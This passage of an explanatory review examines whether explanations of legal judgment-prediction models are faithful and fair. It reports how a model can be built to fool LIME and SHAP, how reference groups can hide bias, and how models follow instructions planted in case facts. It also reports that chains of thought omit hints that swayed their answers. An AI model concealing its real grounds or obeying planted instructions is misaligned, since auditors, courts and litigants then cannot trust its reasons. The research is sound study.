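| Macro-F1 (higher is better) | 0.670 → 0.656 | 0.661 → 0.657 |
| Gap between groups, gender | 0.149 → 0.156 | 0.157 → 0.151 |
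| Gap between groups, ethnicity | 0.119 → 0.117 | 0.121 → 0.121 |
| Sufficiency gap of SHAP explanations (lower is better) | 0.128 → 0.170 | 0.123 → 0.162 |

The group gaps are differences in how often the model predicts an allegation, averaged over the seven articles with enough cases. The sufficiency gap uses the 5% of tokens with the highest SHAP scores.

The penalty did not reduce the group gaps, and the small drop in F1 was about the size of the variation between seeds. With one seed alone, the penalty would have appeared to improve the predictions. But the explanations became less sufficient for all five seeds, and integrated gradients showed the same pattern. Using shuffled pairs had almost exactly the same effect, so the damage came from pushing words apart, regardless of stereotypes.

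With the penalty, the sufficiency gap between the model's new and original predictions grew from 0.160 when the model kept 1% of the tokens to 0.180 when it kept 10%. Under integrated gradients it grew from 0.168 to 0.257. This is puzzling, because keeping more of the important tokens should bring the model closer to its original prediction. At least 90% of each text was masked in these tests. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may distort the results, but they did not correct for the model's output on blank text. The penalty may therefore have changed how the model reacts to mostly masked text, rather than how well the highlights represent its normal behaviour.

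The fairness measures are also rough. El Kacemi and colleagues inferred the groups from keywords, and 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained a gender word, which left only 69 for comparison. The ethnicity split was more even, at 136 to 864. A gap between groups isn't necessarily unfair, since asylum seekers may allege torture more often than people in property disputes. A second measure, which compares the model's errors across groups, improved slightly for gender and worsened slightly for ethnicity.

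El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that measuring explanation quality cannot replace testing for fairness. This holds even if masking caused the change in sufficiency, because an auditor who checked only that score would have seen a clear change while the gaps between groups stayed the same. But nothing they tried made the model fairer, so they could not test whether the explanations would have reflected a real improvement. They name this as the next experiment.

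### The same court, divided by state

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) had reached a similar conclusion with other Strasbourg data in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*. They used 4,500 cases, each about a single article, and compared the model's F1 score on cases against Eastern European states with its score on the rest. They tried four ways of making the model fairer and three designs that first select a rationale and then predict from it.

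| Models | F1 gap between the groups | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Match with reference rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.2 | 77.4 | 48.8 |
| Four fairness methods | 0.5 to 3.0 | 77.0 to 78.8 | 49.2 to 50.5 |
| Three rationale designs | 0.6 to 2.5 | 73.2 to 74.5 | 50.9 to 57.1 |

The rationale designs matched the reference passages better but did not treat the two groups more equally. The fairness methods did not narrow the gap between the groups, though that gap was already very small in the ordinary model.

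Sufficiency barely changed under Brandl and colleagues' fairness methods but clearly worsened in El Kacemi and colleagues' experiment. The two studies measured different things. Brandl and colleagues gave the passages each model selected to one separate, larger model and scored its predictions. This measures how informative the passages are, not whether the original model relied on them.

Another of their experiments is more encouraging for highlights. They edited a collection of medical workers' biographies so that all the nurses and psychologists in the training data were women and all the surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The ordinary model trained on these texts classified none of the male nurses as nurses, and the explanations gave words like "she" and "mrs." high scores for nurses. Highlights can therefore expose a crude bias, at least when nobody is trying to hide it.

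### When someone wants to hide the reason

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a developer can hide even an extreme bias from both methods. They built a model that rated real defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone but ignored race in the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create.

LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set. SHAP did so for 84% of them, or 67% in a version with two irrelevant features. The disguised model matched the original racist model on all real defendants in the LIME test, but on only 91% in the SHAP test.

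The experiments used tables rather than court files, so the success rates may not carry over to judgment predictors. But Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that the weakness affects every post-hoc method that treats the model as a closed box, unless the examiner makes assumptions about what causes what.

Bordt and colleagues think outright deception is rarely necessary. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the true explanation, as when a developer is looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, in which the provider would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest, as when a bank has refused a loan. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison data. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they give the bank plenty of room to find an explanation that suits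 it.

SHAP scores a feature relative to a reference group, so the choice of group can hide discrimination. For example, a simple predictor might subtract 0.20 from every Tajik applicant's probability of success. If only 1% of the reference group is Tajik, K.I.'s nationality gets a score of about −0.20. If the vendor compares him only with other Tajik applicants, the score is zero, because they all get the same deduction. The vendor could defend this choice as comparing like with like.

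Some uses of judgment predictors are cooperative. For example, a lawyer who runs one on a client's case before filing has good reason to want an accurate explanation and can choose the explanation method. But once a prediction has influenced a judge or the order in which a court hears cases, the vendor wants to keep its contract and the court wants to defend its decision, so Bordt and colleagues' warning applies fully to the explanation the losing party receives.

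### Fixing the method or opening the model

A rule that fixes the explanation method, its settings, the random seed and the comparison data before anyone sees a case would give both parties the same explanation. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, want developers to name the explanation method whenever they submit a system to a regulator. They tested three very accurate models for chest X-rays. One had the most stable explanations under one method, scoring 0.777, but under another method its score was 17% lower and a different model ranked first. A vendor's claim of "stable explanations" therefore means little unless the vendor names the method.

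Requiring a particular explanation method would stop parties from choosing whichever method gives the explanation they want, but it could also help a dishonest developer, who would know which method to fool. Slack and colleagues found that models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A court could therefore require the developer to hand over a sealed copy of the model first, and let an examiner add a second method later. An appeal court could also use the sealed copy to rerun the version that made the original prediction, even if the vendor had since retrained the model.

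A court could also ask how easily adding other parts of the file to an explanation's selected passages would change the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes a test that adds a few unselected features to the selected ones and records how often the prediction stays the same. For the three paragraphs selected in K.I.'s case, there are 91 ways to add one or two of the other thirteen. If the prediction stayed the same in 80 of them, the rate would be 88%. Selections by LIME and SHAP that look alike can have very different rates, so a reader could not guess the rate from the highlights.

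Bordt and colleagues prefer testing the model directly. Anyone able to check the provider's explanations must be able to run the model, so they can test it for bias without those explanations, for instance by changing every mention of K.I.'s nationality. Full access to the code and training data would also expose tampering, but it would not show which of several reasonable explanation methods was right.

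This is convincing for questions about fairness, where the examiner knows what to look for. It is less convincing for K.I.'s lawyer, who has sixteen paragraphs and doesn't know which of them lowered the prediction. Highlights could suggest where to start, if the lawyer or an independent examiner chose the method and then checked the highlighted paragraphs by editing them and rerunning the model. Few applicants could pay for that work, so the court would probably have to appoint the examiner.

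## Do written reasons show what decided the outcome?

Suppose a prompted language model predicts that Russia breached Article 5 in K.I.'s case, and writes that 49 and 79 days were too long to decide his appeals. His lawyer could check this reason in the same way as a highlight, by shortening the delays in the file and running the model again. If the model still predicts a breach but now gives the detention pending extradition as the reason, the long delays were not necessary for its prediction.

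If the prediction changes to "no breach", the delay affected the prediction. But the change would not prove that the model used the sentence it wrote about the delay, because a hierarchical BERT, which writes no reasons, could respond to the dates in the same way.

Written reasons, such as a chain of thought, can influence a model's verdict only if they come before it. FactLegalLlama gives its reasons after the verdict, so they cannot have caused it, though they may still correctly describe what did.

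### Changing the facts

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a general version of the lawyer's test. Researchers change the factors in the input that a chain of thought presents as decisive, then compare the new answer with the one the chain implies. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) similarly define faithfulness in terms of the concepts that an explanation names as influences on the answer.

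The largest test of this kind on court cases used the step-by-step model from *JPO*. In each of 500 Chinese criminal cases, lawyers edited one decisive fact, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The researchers counted how often the model's predicted article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires.

| Version of the model | Output changed as the law requires |
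|---|---|
| Before any legal training | 43% |
| Trained to imitate written reasons | 61% |
| Trained further with JPO's rewards | 83% |
| Same training, but with reasons argued backwards from the verdict | 60% |

The last row needs some explanation. A stronger language model wrote the reasons used for training, and it could see the court's judgment. When the researchers let it start from the answer, the model trained on its reasons responded much less well to changed facts. Training on reasons that work from the facts to the outcome therefore seems to teach a model something useful.

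The researchers tested the model by changing the facts, not its reasoning. Their results therefore support the claim that its predictions respond to legally important facts, which is weaker than their conclusion that its reasoning drives its predictions. Even the best version failed to respond properly in about one case in six.

A model could also do well on such a test by changing its output after almost any edit. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs edits that should change the outcome, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one, with edits that should not, such as changing the defendant's ethnicity. For the edits that should matter, the basic score counts any change, right or wrong, so the researchers also check whether the model cites the correct statute. They conclude that existing models are too sensitive to irrelevant details and often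 confuse similar offences. Their baselines included GPT-5.2, a recent OpenAI model, but they tested its decisions, not whether its reasons were faithful.

Jambula's FACET (2026) comes closer to testing the reasons. It alters the facts of American tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, and checks whether the model updates its account of which factors mattered. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports that the accounts updated for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. A possible reason is that models routinely mention textbook factors, whatever the facts of the case. If so, lawyers should be most suspicious of the parts of an explanation that sound most like a textbook, even though those parts are the most likely to convince them.

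### Swapping the law

Sadhu and colleagues kept the facts the same, replaced the legal authority with an unrelated one, and checked whether the model's verdict changed. They prompted the model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on, and finish with a verdict in a fixed format.

In one illustration, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without his consent. The model must first decide whether this breached Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether the same facts breached Article 3, on torture. A typical reply restates the article in its first sentence and then gives the verdict. If the model finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, its verdict has changed with the article.

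They ran versions of this test on four benchmarks and seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They did not run every test on every model.

| Benchmark | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 for Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court | "Criminal procedure" for "economic activity" | 30.0–76.7% |
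| ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements) | One contractual obligation for another | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD (rulings in US decisions) | The name of a cited precedent for "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but the question usually included the authority and the prompt told them to name one. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. This seems right, since a model that always repeats the article from the question gives the reader no information by repeating it.

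Neither a larger model nor legal training solved the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 40% of the Strasbourg cases, well within the range of the smaller models, though it had the highest rate on the Supreme Court cases. A model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general models. Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct that model from published parts, so the result may not hold for the original.

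The CaseHOLD result is the easiest to excuse, although it looks the worst. In this task, the model reads an excerpt from an American decision and chooses which of five statements describes the ruling of a cited case. Replacing the cited case's name leaves the rest of the excerpt intact, which may be enough to identify the ruling. A good lawyer might give the same answer with or without the name. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show whether a model ignored the citation or didn't need it.

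### A swap changes the question

The Strasbourg test has a more serious weakness, because replacing Article 8 with Article 3 also changes the question the model has to answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether Russia breached Article 3 in K.I.'s case and then whether it breached Article 5. The correct answer to both questions is yes, so a model that applied each article perfectly would give the same verdict twice, and the test would show that the authority had no effect.

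To reduce this problem, Sadhu and colleagues ran five of the models on cases where the state breached exactly one of the two articles. A model that always answers correctly must change its verdict between the two articles in every case. The five models did so in only 21.4% to 53.3% of cases. The rate was higher than in the original sample for three models and lower for two.

These cases create a different difficulty, because a model that keeps the same verdict has now got one of the two questions wrong. It may have ignored the article, or it may have considered the article and misjudged the facts. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its verdict changes when both answers are right or both are wrong:

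0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Such a model would change its verdict in only 68% of the cases even if it always considered the article. The five models' accuracy on the Article 8 question in the original sample ranged from 48% to 89%, so ordinary mistakes probably explain part of the shortfall. They probably don't explain all of it, because the most accurate model, at 89%, should have changed its verdict in roughly 80% of the cases but did so in 48%.

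A model's verdict might also change because of the new wording rather than the new article. Sadhu and colleagues checked this by rephrasing the question without altering its meaning. Rephrasing changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, and for every model tested it did so less often than the swap. Sensitivity to wording therefore probably explains some of the swap's effect, but not most of it for most models.

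Another check replaced the real article with a made-up one. For two of the five models, the verdict changed more often with the fake article than with Article 3. Sadhu and colleagues see this as a sign that they have not fully solved the problem. But the fake article is an odd baseline, since nobody can breach a provision that does not exist. Half of the original cases involved a breach of Article 8, so an accurate model would change its verdict in about half of the cases. Those two models came close to this, at 43% and 52%.

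Each figure is also based on only about 30 cases. For the Strasbourg model with the lowest rate, 31%, the plausible range is 14% to 48%. Most differences between models could be due to chance, though a second pair of articles gave similar results, with changes in 46% to 66% of cases.

Sadhu and colleagues also tracked which verdict the models' internal numbers favoured at the end of each sentence, to see whether a model settled on its verdict before citing the legal authority for it. This never happened in the Strasbourg cases, but the models nearly always named the article in their opening sentence, so they had almost no chance to settle earlier. In 20% to 70% of cases, the models named the article again after settling. The researchers suggest that models may restate the law as a formality and then decide from the facts, but they accept that their measurements cannot confirm this.

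They also found that when the case facts contained a planted instruction to reach a particular verdict, models often followed it. Good written reasons therefore do not protect a court from manipulation by whoever drafts the facts.

Nobody appears to have published an authority-swap test of a current frontier model, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The basic test would be easy to run because it needs only two prompts per case. Better models should make fewer mistakes on the cases where the correct answers differ, which would make any remaining failures easier to interpret.

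### When the model trusts the wrong law

A verdict that depends on the law in the prompt is not necessarily safer. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as when one repeals another. They gave the models passages from the laws, then altered details such as the date a law took effect. The prompt allowed the models to ignore passages that seemed misleading.

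The models often relied on the altered passages anyway, and larger models did so more often. In comparable medical tests, accurate reference material helped models more reliably. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that legal questions are harder in this respect because the right answer depends on which text is valid at a given time.

These were exam questions rather than judgments, but a predictor that retrieves statutes before writing its reasons could have the same problem. If it retrieved an outdated version of Article 5, its verdict might be wrong because it followed that text faithfully. Bose's citation checker would catch a repealed statute, but a court would also need to check that the quoted wording is accurate.

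### Chains of thought that leave something out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for treating a chain of thought as an explanation. Applied to K.I.'s case, they are roughly as follows:

- **Relevance:** changing a step, such as "79 days is too long", should affect the verdict.
- **Dependence:** the verdict should result from the written steps and not from something else, such as Russia's record of losing.
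- **Completeness:** the chain should mention every important influence.
- **Soundness:** the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning, including legal ones.

Soundness does not really belong with the other criteria for faithfulness, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would still be faithful. Barez and colleagues partly concede this when they write that soundness is not strictly required.

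A model's chain of thought can fail to show how it reached its answer in several ways. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Older models often picked that position in new questions too, but wrote detailed arguments that never mentioned it. In other experiments, models made an error in an early step and then reached the right answer without correcting the error in writing. A model asked to add 36 and 59 partly used a memorised shortcut, but described the method children learn at school.

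Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance fell into this group, which is too few to say much about legal research.

Completeness is the easiest condition to test. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as an expert's suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

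*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this with 12 open reasoning models and 498 exam questions, only a few of which concerned law. The models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low earlier figures do not hold for all models. Training seemed to matter more than model size. The measurements are rough, however, because three automatic methods for deciding whether a reply acknowledged the hint gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

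Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Final answers are shorter, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is still worrying for courts, because a litigant will usually receive the final answer, and many companies do not show users the full chain of thought. If a prosecutor's recommendation in the file had swayed the prediction, the reasons sent to the defence might not mention it. A court that wants to review written reasons should therefore ask for the chain of thought as well.

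### Predicting the model from its own explanation

The results so far come from looking for failures in explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. In the paper's example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then sees a similar patient's details and predicts the model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. If the model's decision depended on the first patient's age, a good explanation would help the observer predict its answer for an older patient.

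Their measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if an observer is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28. A gain of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, and a negative gain means the explanation made the observer less accurate.

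Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five other language models as observers. Explanations helped the observers for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

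Most of the observers' errors remained after they read the explanations. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. For the best models, around 7% were highly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

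The seven datasets covered three medical conditions, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, but no legal cases. All except the moral dilemmas dataset described each person by a short list of features, so Mayne and colleagues could find real examples that differed in only one or two features. They chose real examples partly because artificial ones can be incoherent, for instance by giving a patient contradictory medical details. Courts rarely decide two cases that are so alike, so lawyers would have to write the variations, as they did for *JPO*.

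These results are compatible with those on authority swaps. An explanation can help an observer because it mentions the right facts, even if the article it cites had no influence on the verdict. A lawyer advising many clients would benefit from explanations that remove a third of the errors. An individual litigant has more reason to worry about the 7%, because nothing in a misleading explanation shows that it is wrong to rely on it.

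### Legal factors inside the model

Researchers can also look for legal concepts in a model's internal numbers, without relying on what it writes. Zhang and Ashley did this for CATO's 26 legal factors, using three small open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the model's internal numbers for a passage to predict whether a factor is present. For every factor, given one passage with the factor and one without, the probe ranked the passage with the factor higher at least 99.8% of the time.

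They then looked for the factors in much smaller parts of the models, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a small selection from thousands of learned features. The best single feature for each factor ranked the passages correctly about 95% of the time on average, and the best five did so nearly 99% of the time. Five features chosen at random did only slightly better than chance.

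These results are weak evidence of legal understanding, since simple word counts did almost as well as the full probe. The short passages for each factor probably share a vocabulary, and a model can represent words without representing their legal significance. In one model, the same feature was the best indicator of two different factors: that the information *could* be reverse-engineered, and that the defendant *had* reverse-engineered it. The first factor weakens the plaintiff's claim that there was a secret, while the second concerns how the defendant obtained it. A feature that responds to any mention of reverse engineering would indicate both.

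Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the factor in its prediction. A probe could probably find K.I.'s year of birth in a model's internal numbers, but this would not mean that his age affected the outcome the model predicted. To test for use, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether the output changes, which Zhang and Ashley propose as a next step. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did something similar by erasing legal concepts from a Strasbourg classifier, but too few cases had the necessary annotations for a clear result.

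### Phrases that work together

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied which combinations of phrases affect a model's verdict. Legal experts picked ten informative phrases in each case, and the researchers ran the model with every possible combination of them hidden, which made 1,024 versions of each case. They represented the model's score for a verdict as a sum of AND effects, which apply only if all the phrases in a group are visible, and OR effects, which apply if at least one of them is.

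The earlier example of K.I.'s two paragraphs about torture fits this scheme. The probability was 0.40 with neither paragraph and 0.80 with either or both, which is a starting value of 0.40 plus an OR effect of 0.40. Occlusion gave each paragraph a score of zero, whereas this method would show that either one is enough to raise the probability to 0.80.

The experts and volunteers marked which phrases were relevant to the verdict, and the researchers calculated how much of the total effect came from legitimate combinations:

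reliable share = total size of legitimate effects / total size of all effects

One study tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 cases from each of several datasets, including Strasbourg and Chinese cases. More than half of the effects were unreliable, even where the verdict was correct.

In one Chinese case, two men, whom the researchers call Andy and Bob, quarrelled with Charlie. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. A legal model called SaulLM correctly predicted a verdict of "assault" for Andy, but only 41.5% of the effects on its score were reliable. The phrase "with a shovel" strongly raised the score for assault, and "death" strongly lowered it, although both described what Bob did. Written reasons that mentioned only the axe and the bite would have been legally sound, but they would have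 left out the effect of Bob's actions on the score.

The low percentage exaggerates the problem in this case. The measure ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so "with a shovel" (+0.93) and "death" (−1.04) count as almost 2 points of unreliable influence, although together they moved the score by only about 0.11. Chen and colleagues found that more than 60% of all effects cancelled out like this. They see the cancellation as a sign of confusion in the model, but it also reduced the unreliable phrases' influence on the verdict.

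A more basic doubt is that the formula can match any model's outputs exactly, however the model works inside, because it has a separate weight for every combination of phrases. The match is more informative if a few large weights are enough, as Chen and colleagues report. But it still describes how the model responds to text with phrases hidden, which raises the same problem as other deletion tests.

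Their most convincing result comes from changing the victim's job in another of the Chinese cases, in which two men with a knife robbed someone on the way home from work. SaulLM's verdict was robbery when the text described the victim as a judge, lawyer or policeman, but not when it described the victim as a volunteer or programmer. More than 80% of the effects counted as reliable for both the judge and the volunteer, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have missed the bias. Changing the job and rerunning the model exposed it, and a lawyer could run the same test without access to the model's internal numbers.

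## Do the model's grounds match legal grounds, and do lawyers agree on those?

If a model's predicted verdict changes with the victim's job, the model is clearly using something it shouldn't. Other bad grounds are harder to spot, so researchers usually look for them by comparing the passages highlighted to explain a prediction with those a lawyer marked. The match is nearly always poor. That could be because the model relies on the wrong facts, because the highlights don't show what it relies on, or because another lawyer would have marked different passages.

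### What gave the Strasbourg outcomes away

The best-documented bad ground for a model's predictions is the word "represented". Santosh and colleagues examined a training set with 3,551 Strasbourg cases labelled violations and 3,549 labelled non-violations. But 2,608 of the supposed non-violations were applications the Court had rejected as inadmissible, without deciding whether the state had breached anyone's rights.

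Inadmissible cases nearly always open with the stock sentence about the applicant that contains the word. In other cases, a section on procedure comes first, so the facts start at a higher paragraph number. As a result, the two classes look different before anyone considers the law:

| Training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |
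| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |

The mix of respondent states also differed between the classes.

The models used these clues. An ordinary classifier's macro-F1 on the test cases fell from 81 to 51 out of 100 when Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers. Adding "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation could flip the prediction. These tests are more convincing than any highlight because they show whether changing the text changes the prediction.

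The respondent state is a less clear-cut example. No judge should rule for K.I. just because Russia often loses. But the Court's earlier judgments against Russia over similar removals were a proper part of the reasoning in his case. Some problems, such as prison overcrowding, are also typical of particular states. A model that ignored everything associated with a state might therefore lose some relevant information.

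### Training a model to ignore the clues

Santosh and colleagues tried to remove the clues in two steps. They first trained a series of very small decision trees, each of which predicts the outcome by checking a text for up to three words. After training each tree, they recorded the words it used and deleted them from the data, so the next tree had to use different ones. An expert on the Court then sorted these words into legally relevant and distracting. For the task of predicting any violation, the words she marked as distracting included "represented", "national", "practising" and "lawyer". Sorting a list of words takes much less of an expert's time than marking passages in hundreds of cases.

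The second step, adversarial training, adds small classifiers called discriminators. They try to guess from the model's internal numbers which distracting words a case contains, which state it is against and how long it is. The main model learns to predict the outcome while making those guesses fail:

loss for the main model = outcome error − λ × discriminators' error

The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises traces of the distractors. If the discriminators can no longer detect those traces, the final layer should not be able to use them.

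Santosh and colleagues then ranked each case's paragraphs by integrated gradients and, like Chalkidis and colleagues, measured the percentage of top-ranked paragraphs that a lawyer had also marked. Each column covers 50 cases or fewer.

| Training | Any violation | Violations alleged | Violations found | Found, given the allegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
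| Ordinary | 29.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.5 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| All distractors addressed | 34.5 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 44.9 |

The ordinary model barely beat random choice on the first task. The full treatment added about 3.5 to 6 points, while the main F1 scores for prediction changed by at most 1.3 points. With so few cases, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, but the improvement was consistent across the tasks. The expert who chose the distracting words also marked the passages for the first column, so that gain may partly reflect one person's view. The other three columns use marks that Chalkidis and colleagues had collected earlier, so they are better evidence.

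Even after the treatment, most of the top-ranked paragraphs were ones the lawyer had not marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the models had switched to other spurious clues, which even legal experts might struggle to recognise. The choice of distractors is also debatable. For the last task, the expert classed "religious" as a distractor because the content of a legal rule can't be inferred from the word alone. Another lawyer might well want a model to use it in a case about freedom of religion.

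### Facts for and against in Swiss appeals

Lawyers usually mark only the facts that support the outcome, though most appeals have facts on both sides. For the Swiss study, Santosh and colleagues had a lawyer and two law students mark both kinds in 108 cases, split equally between German, French and Italian. The annotators read the whole judgment, because a fact can count for or against an appeal depending on how the court interpreted it. Their marks therefore show how the court used each fact, which is a demanding standard for models that received only the facts.

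The researchers tested the models by occlusion. They deleted text and counted it as supporting the prediction if the model's confidence fell, and as opposing it if the confidence rose. The best models scored an F1 of 27 out of 100 for supporting passages in German, 49 in French and 20 in Italian. No model scored above 4 for opposing passages in any language.

These scores look terrible, but the scoring rule is partly responsible. A deletion counts as neutral only if the confidence does not move, and neutral text made up 89% of the German test. Small random movements on neutral text therefore produce a flood of false alarms. The German results are easier to interpret next to two rough calculations, which assume that every neutral deletion moves the confidence a little, up or down at random:

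| German appeals | Supporting passages | Opposing passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing every direction at random | 16 | 3 |
| The six kinds of model | 15 to 27 | 2 to 4 |
| Getting every marked passage right | 31 | 7 |

The best German model was well above chance on the facts that supported the outcome, but no model did much better than guessing on the facts against it. A losing party would care most about the opposing facts, since it would raise those on appeal. The experts also agreed less about them.

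Models that predicted better did not reliably give better grounds. Adding machine-translated cases to the training data of the best German model raised its prediction score from 69 to 71, but its score for supporting passages fell from 27 to 22.

Swapping the lower court's name pointed to a similar problem. Training one multilingual model on all three languages, instead of on Italian alone, raised its prediction score on Italian cases from 65 to 71, but also made its predictions depend more on the court's name. Swapping the name turned an approval into a dismissal in 4.9% of cases, up from 1.1% with Italian-only training, and a dismissal into an approval in 4.2%, up from 2.9%. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning which courts' rulings tend to survive an appeal.

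### Five experts on the same Indian appeals

In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) had a law professor and four of his students work separately on the same 56 Indian Supreme Court cases. Each predicted the outcome and marked the sentences that explained it. Using several annotators makes it possible to measure how much they differ from each other, which comparing a model with one lawyer can't show.

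The five experts predicted between 89% and 98% of the outcomes correctly, averaging 94%. The best model got 78%, though on a larger test set. Neither figure measures forecasting, because Malik and colleagues deleted only the end of each judgment, where the court states its decision, and left in much of the reasoning. The experts agreed closely with each other about outcomes, with a kappa of 0.82 out of a possible 1.

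The experts agreed less about the explanations. Three marked a full set of reasons, covering the applicable law and procedural points such as the lower court's jurisdiction, but differed over whether to include factual sentences. The other two often marked only the minimum needed to reach the result. The greatest overlap was between one expert from each group, with about 91% of the shorter selection also appearing in the longer one. The experts disagreed more about how much to mark than about which reasons were good.

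To explain the model's predictions, Malik and colleagues used occlusion, first on blocks of 512 tokens and then on single sentences within the blocks that supported the prediction. They kept about 40% of the sentences in each of those blocks. The model and each expert shared only about a third of the text that either had selected, and this share was almost the same for all five experts. Dividing the shared text by the shorter of the two selections gave higher scores, from 0.59 to 0.83, but a long selection can score well on this measure just by covering more of the judgment.

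The model's highest scores also clustered near the end of the documents, where Indian judges usually give their reasons. A program that always highlighted the last few pages would match the experts fairly often without understanding the case.

In *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, Paul, Mandal and colleagues (2022) compared newer models with the same five experts by measuring how far each model's attention weights differed from the distribution of the experts' marks. A lower figure means a closer match.

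| Model | Prediction score (F1) | Average distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT | 78.2 | 44.9 |
| CaseLawBERT | 82.4 | 50.9 |
| LegalBERT, trained further on Indian law | 83.1 | 43.6 |
| CaseLawBERT, trained further on Indian law | 82.8 | 41.6 |

More training on Indian legal text brought both LegalBERT and CaseLawBERT closer to the experts. But CaseLawBERT, trained on American cases, predicted better than LegalBERT and agreed less with the experts. Attention weights may not reliably show what a model relied on, so the mismatch may be due more to the weights than to the model.

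### Two human rights lawyers

Oana Ichim, the expert who had picked the distracting words for the Strasbourg study, is a former lawyer at the Court. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), she and a law professor who had trained at the Court annotated the same 40 cases. They treated each article the applicant had invoked separately, which gave 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction.

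Xu and colleagues measured the lawyers' agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because both lawyers left most of each text unmarked. The average case had 2,764 words, of which one lawyer marked 485 and the other 373. If they had marked that many words at random, they would still have agreed on about 74% of the words, mostly words that neither marked.

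Their average kappa was 0.24. In a case of average length, a pair with that score would treat about 80% of the words alike but have only about 150 highlighted words in common. Kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 of the 76 pairs scored above 0.4.

Much of the disagreement came from the task itself. The lawyers knew which article the applicant had invoked but not which part of it, and Article 6 covers many separate guarantees. In K.I.'s case, a lawyer told only "Article 5" could reasonably mark the detention orders, the slow appeals or both. The Court's database also left out secondary complaints in about a quarter of the cases, so Xu and colleagues had to add them by hand. Average kappa was 0.15 or lower for both Article 6 and these added complaints, compared with at least 0.26 for the remaining pairs. Agreement also tended to be lower when the statement of facts was longer.

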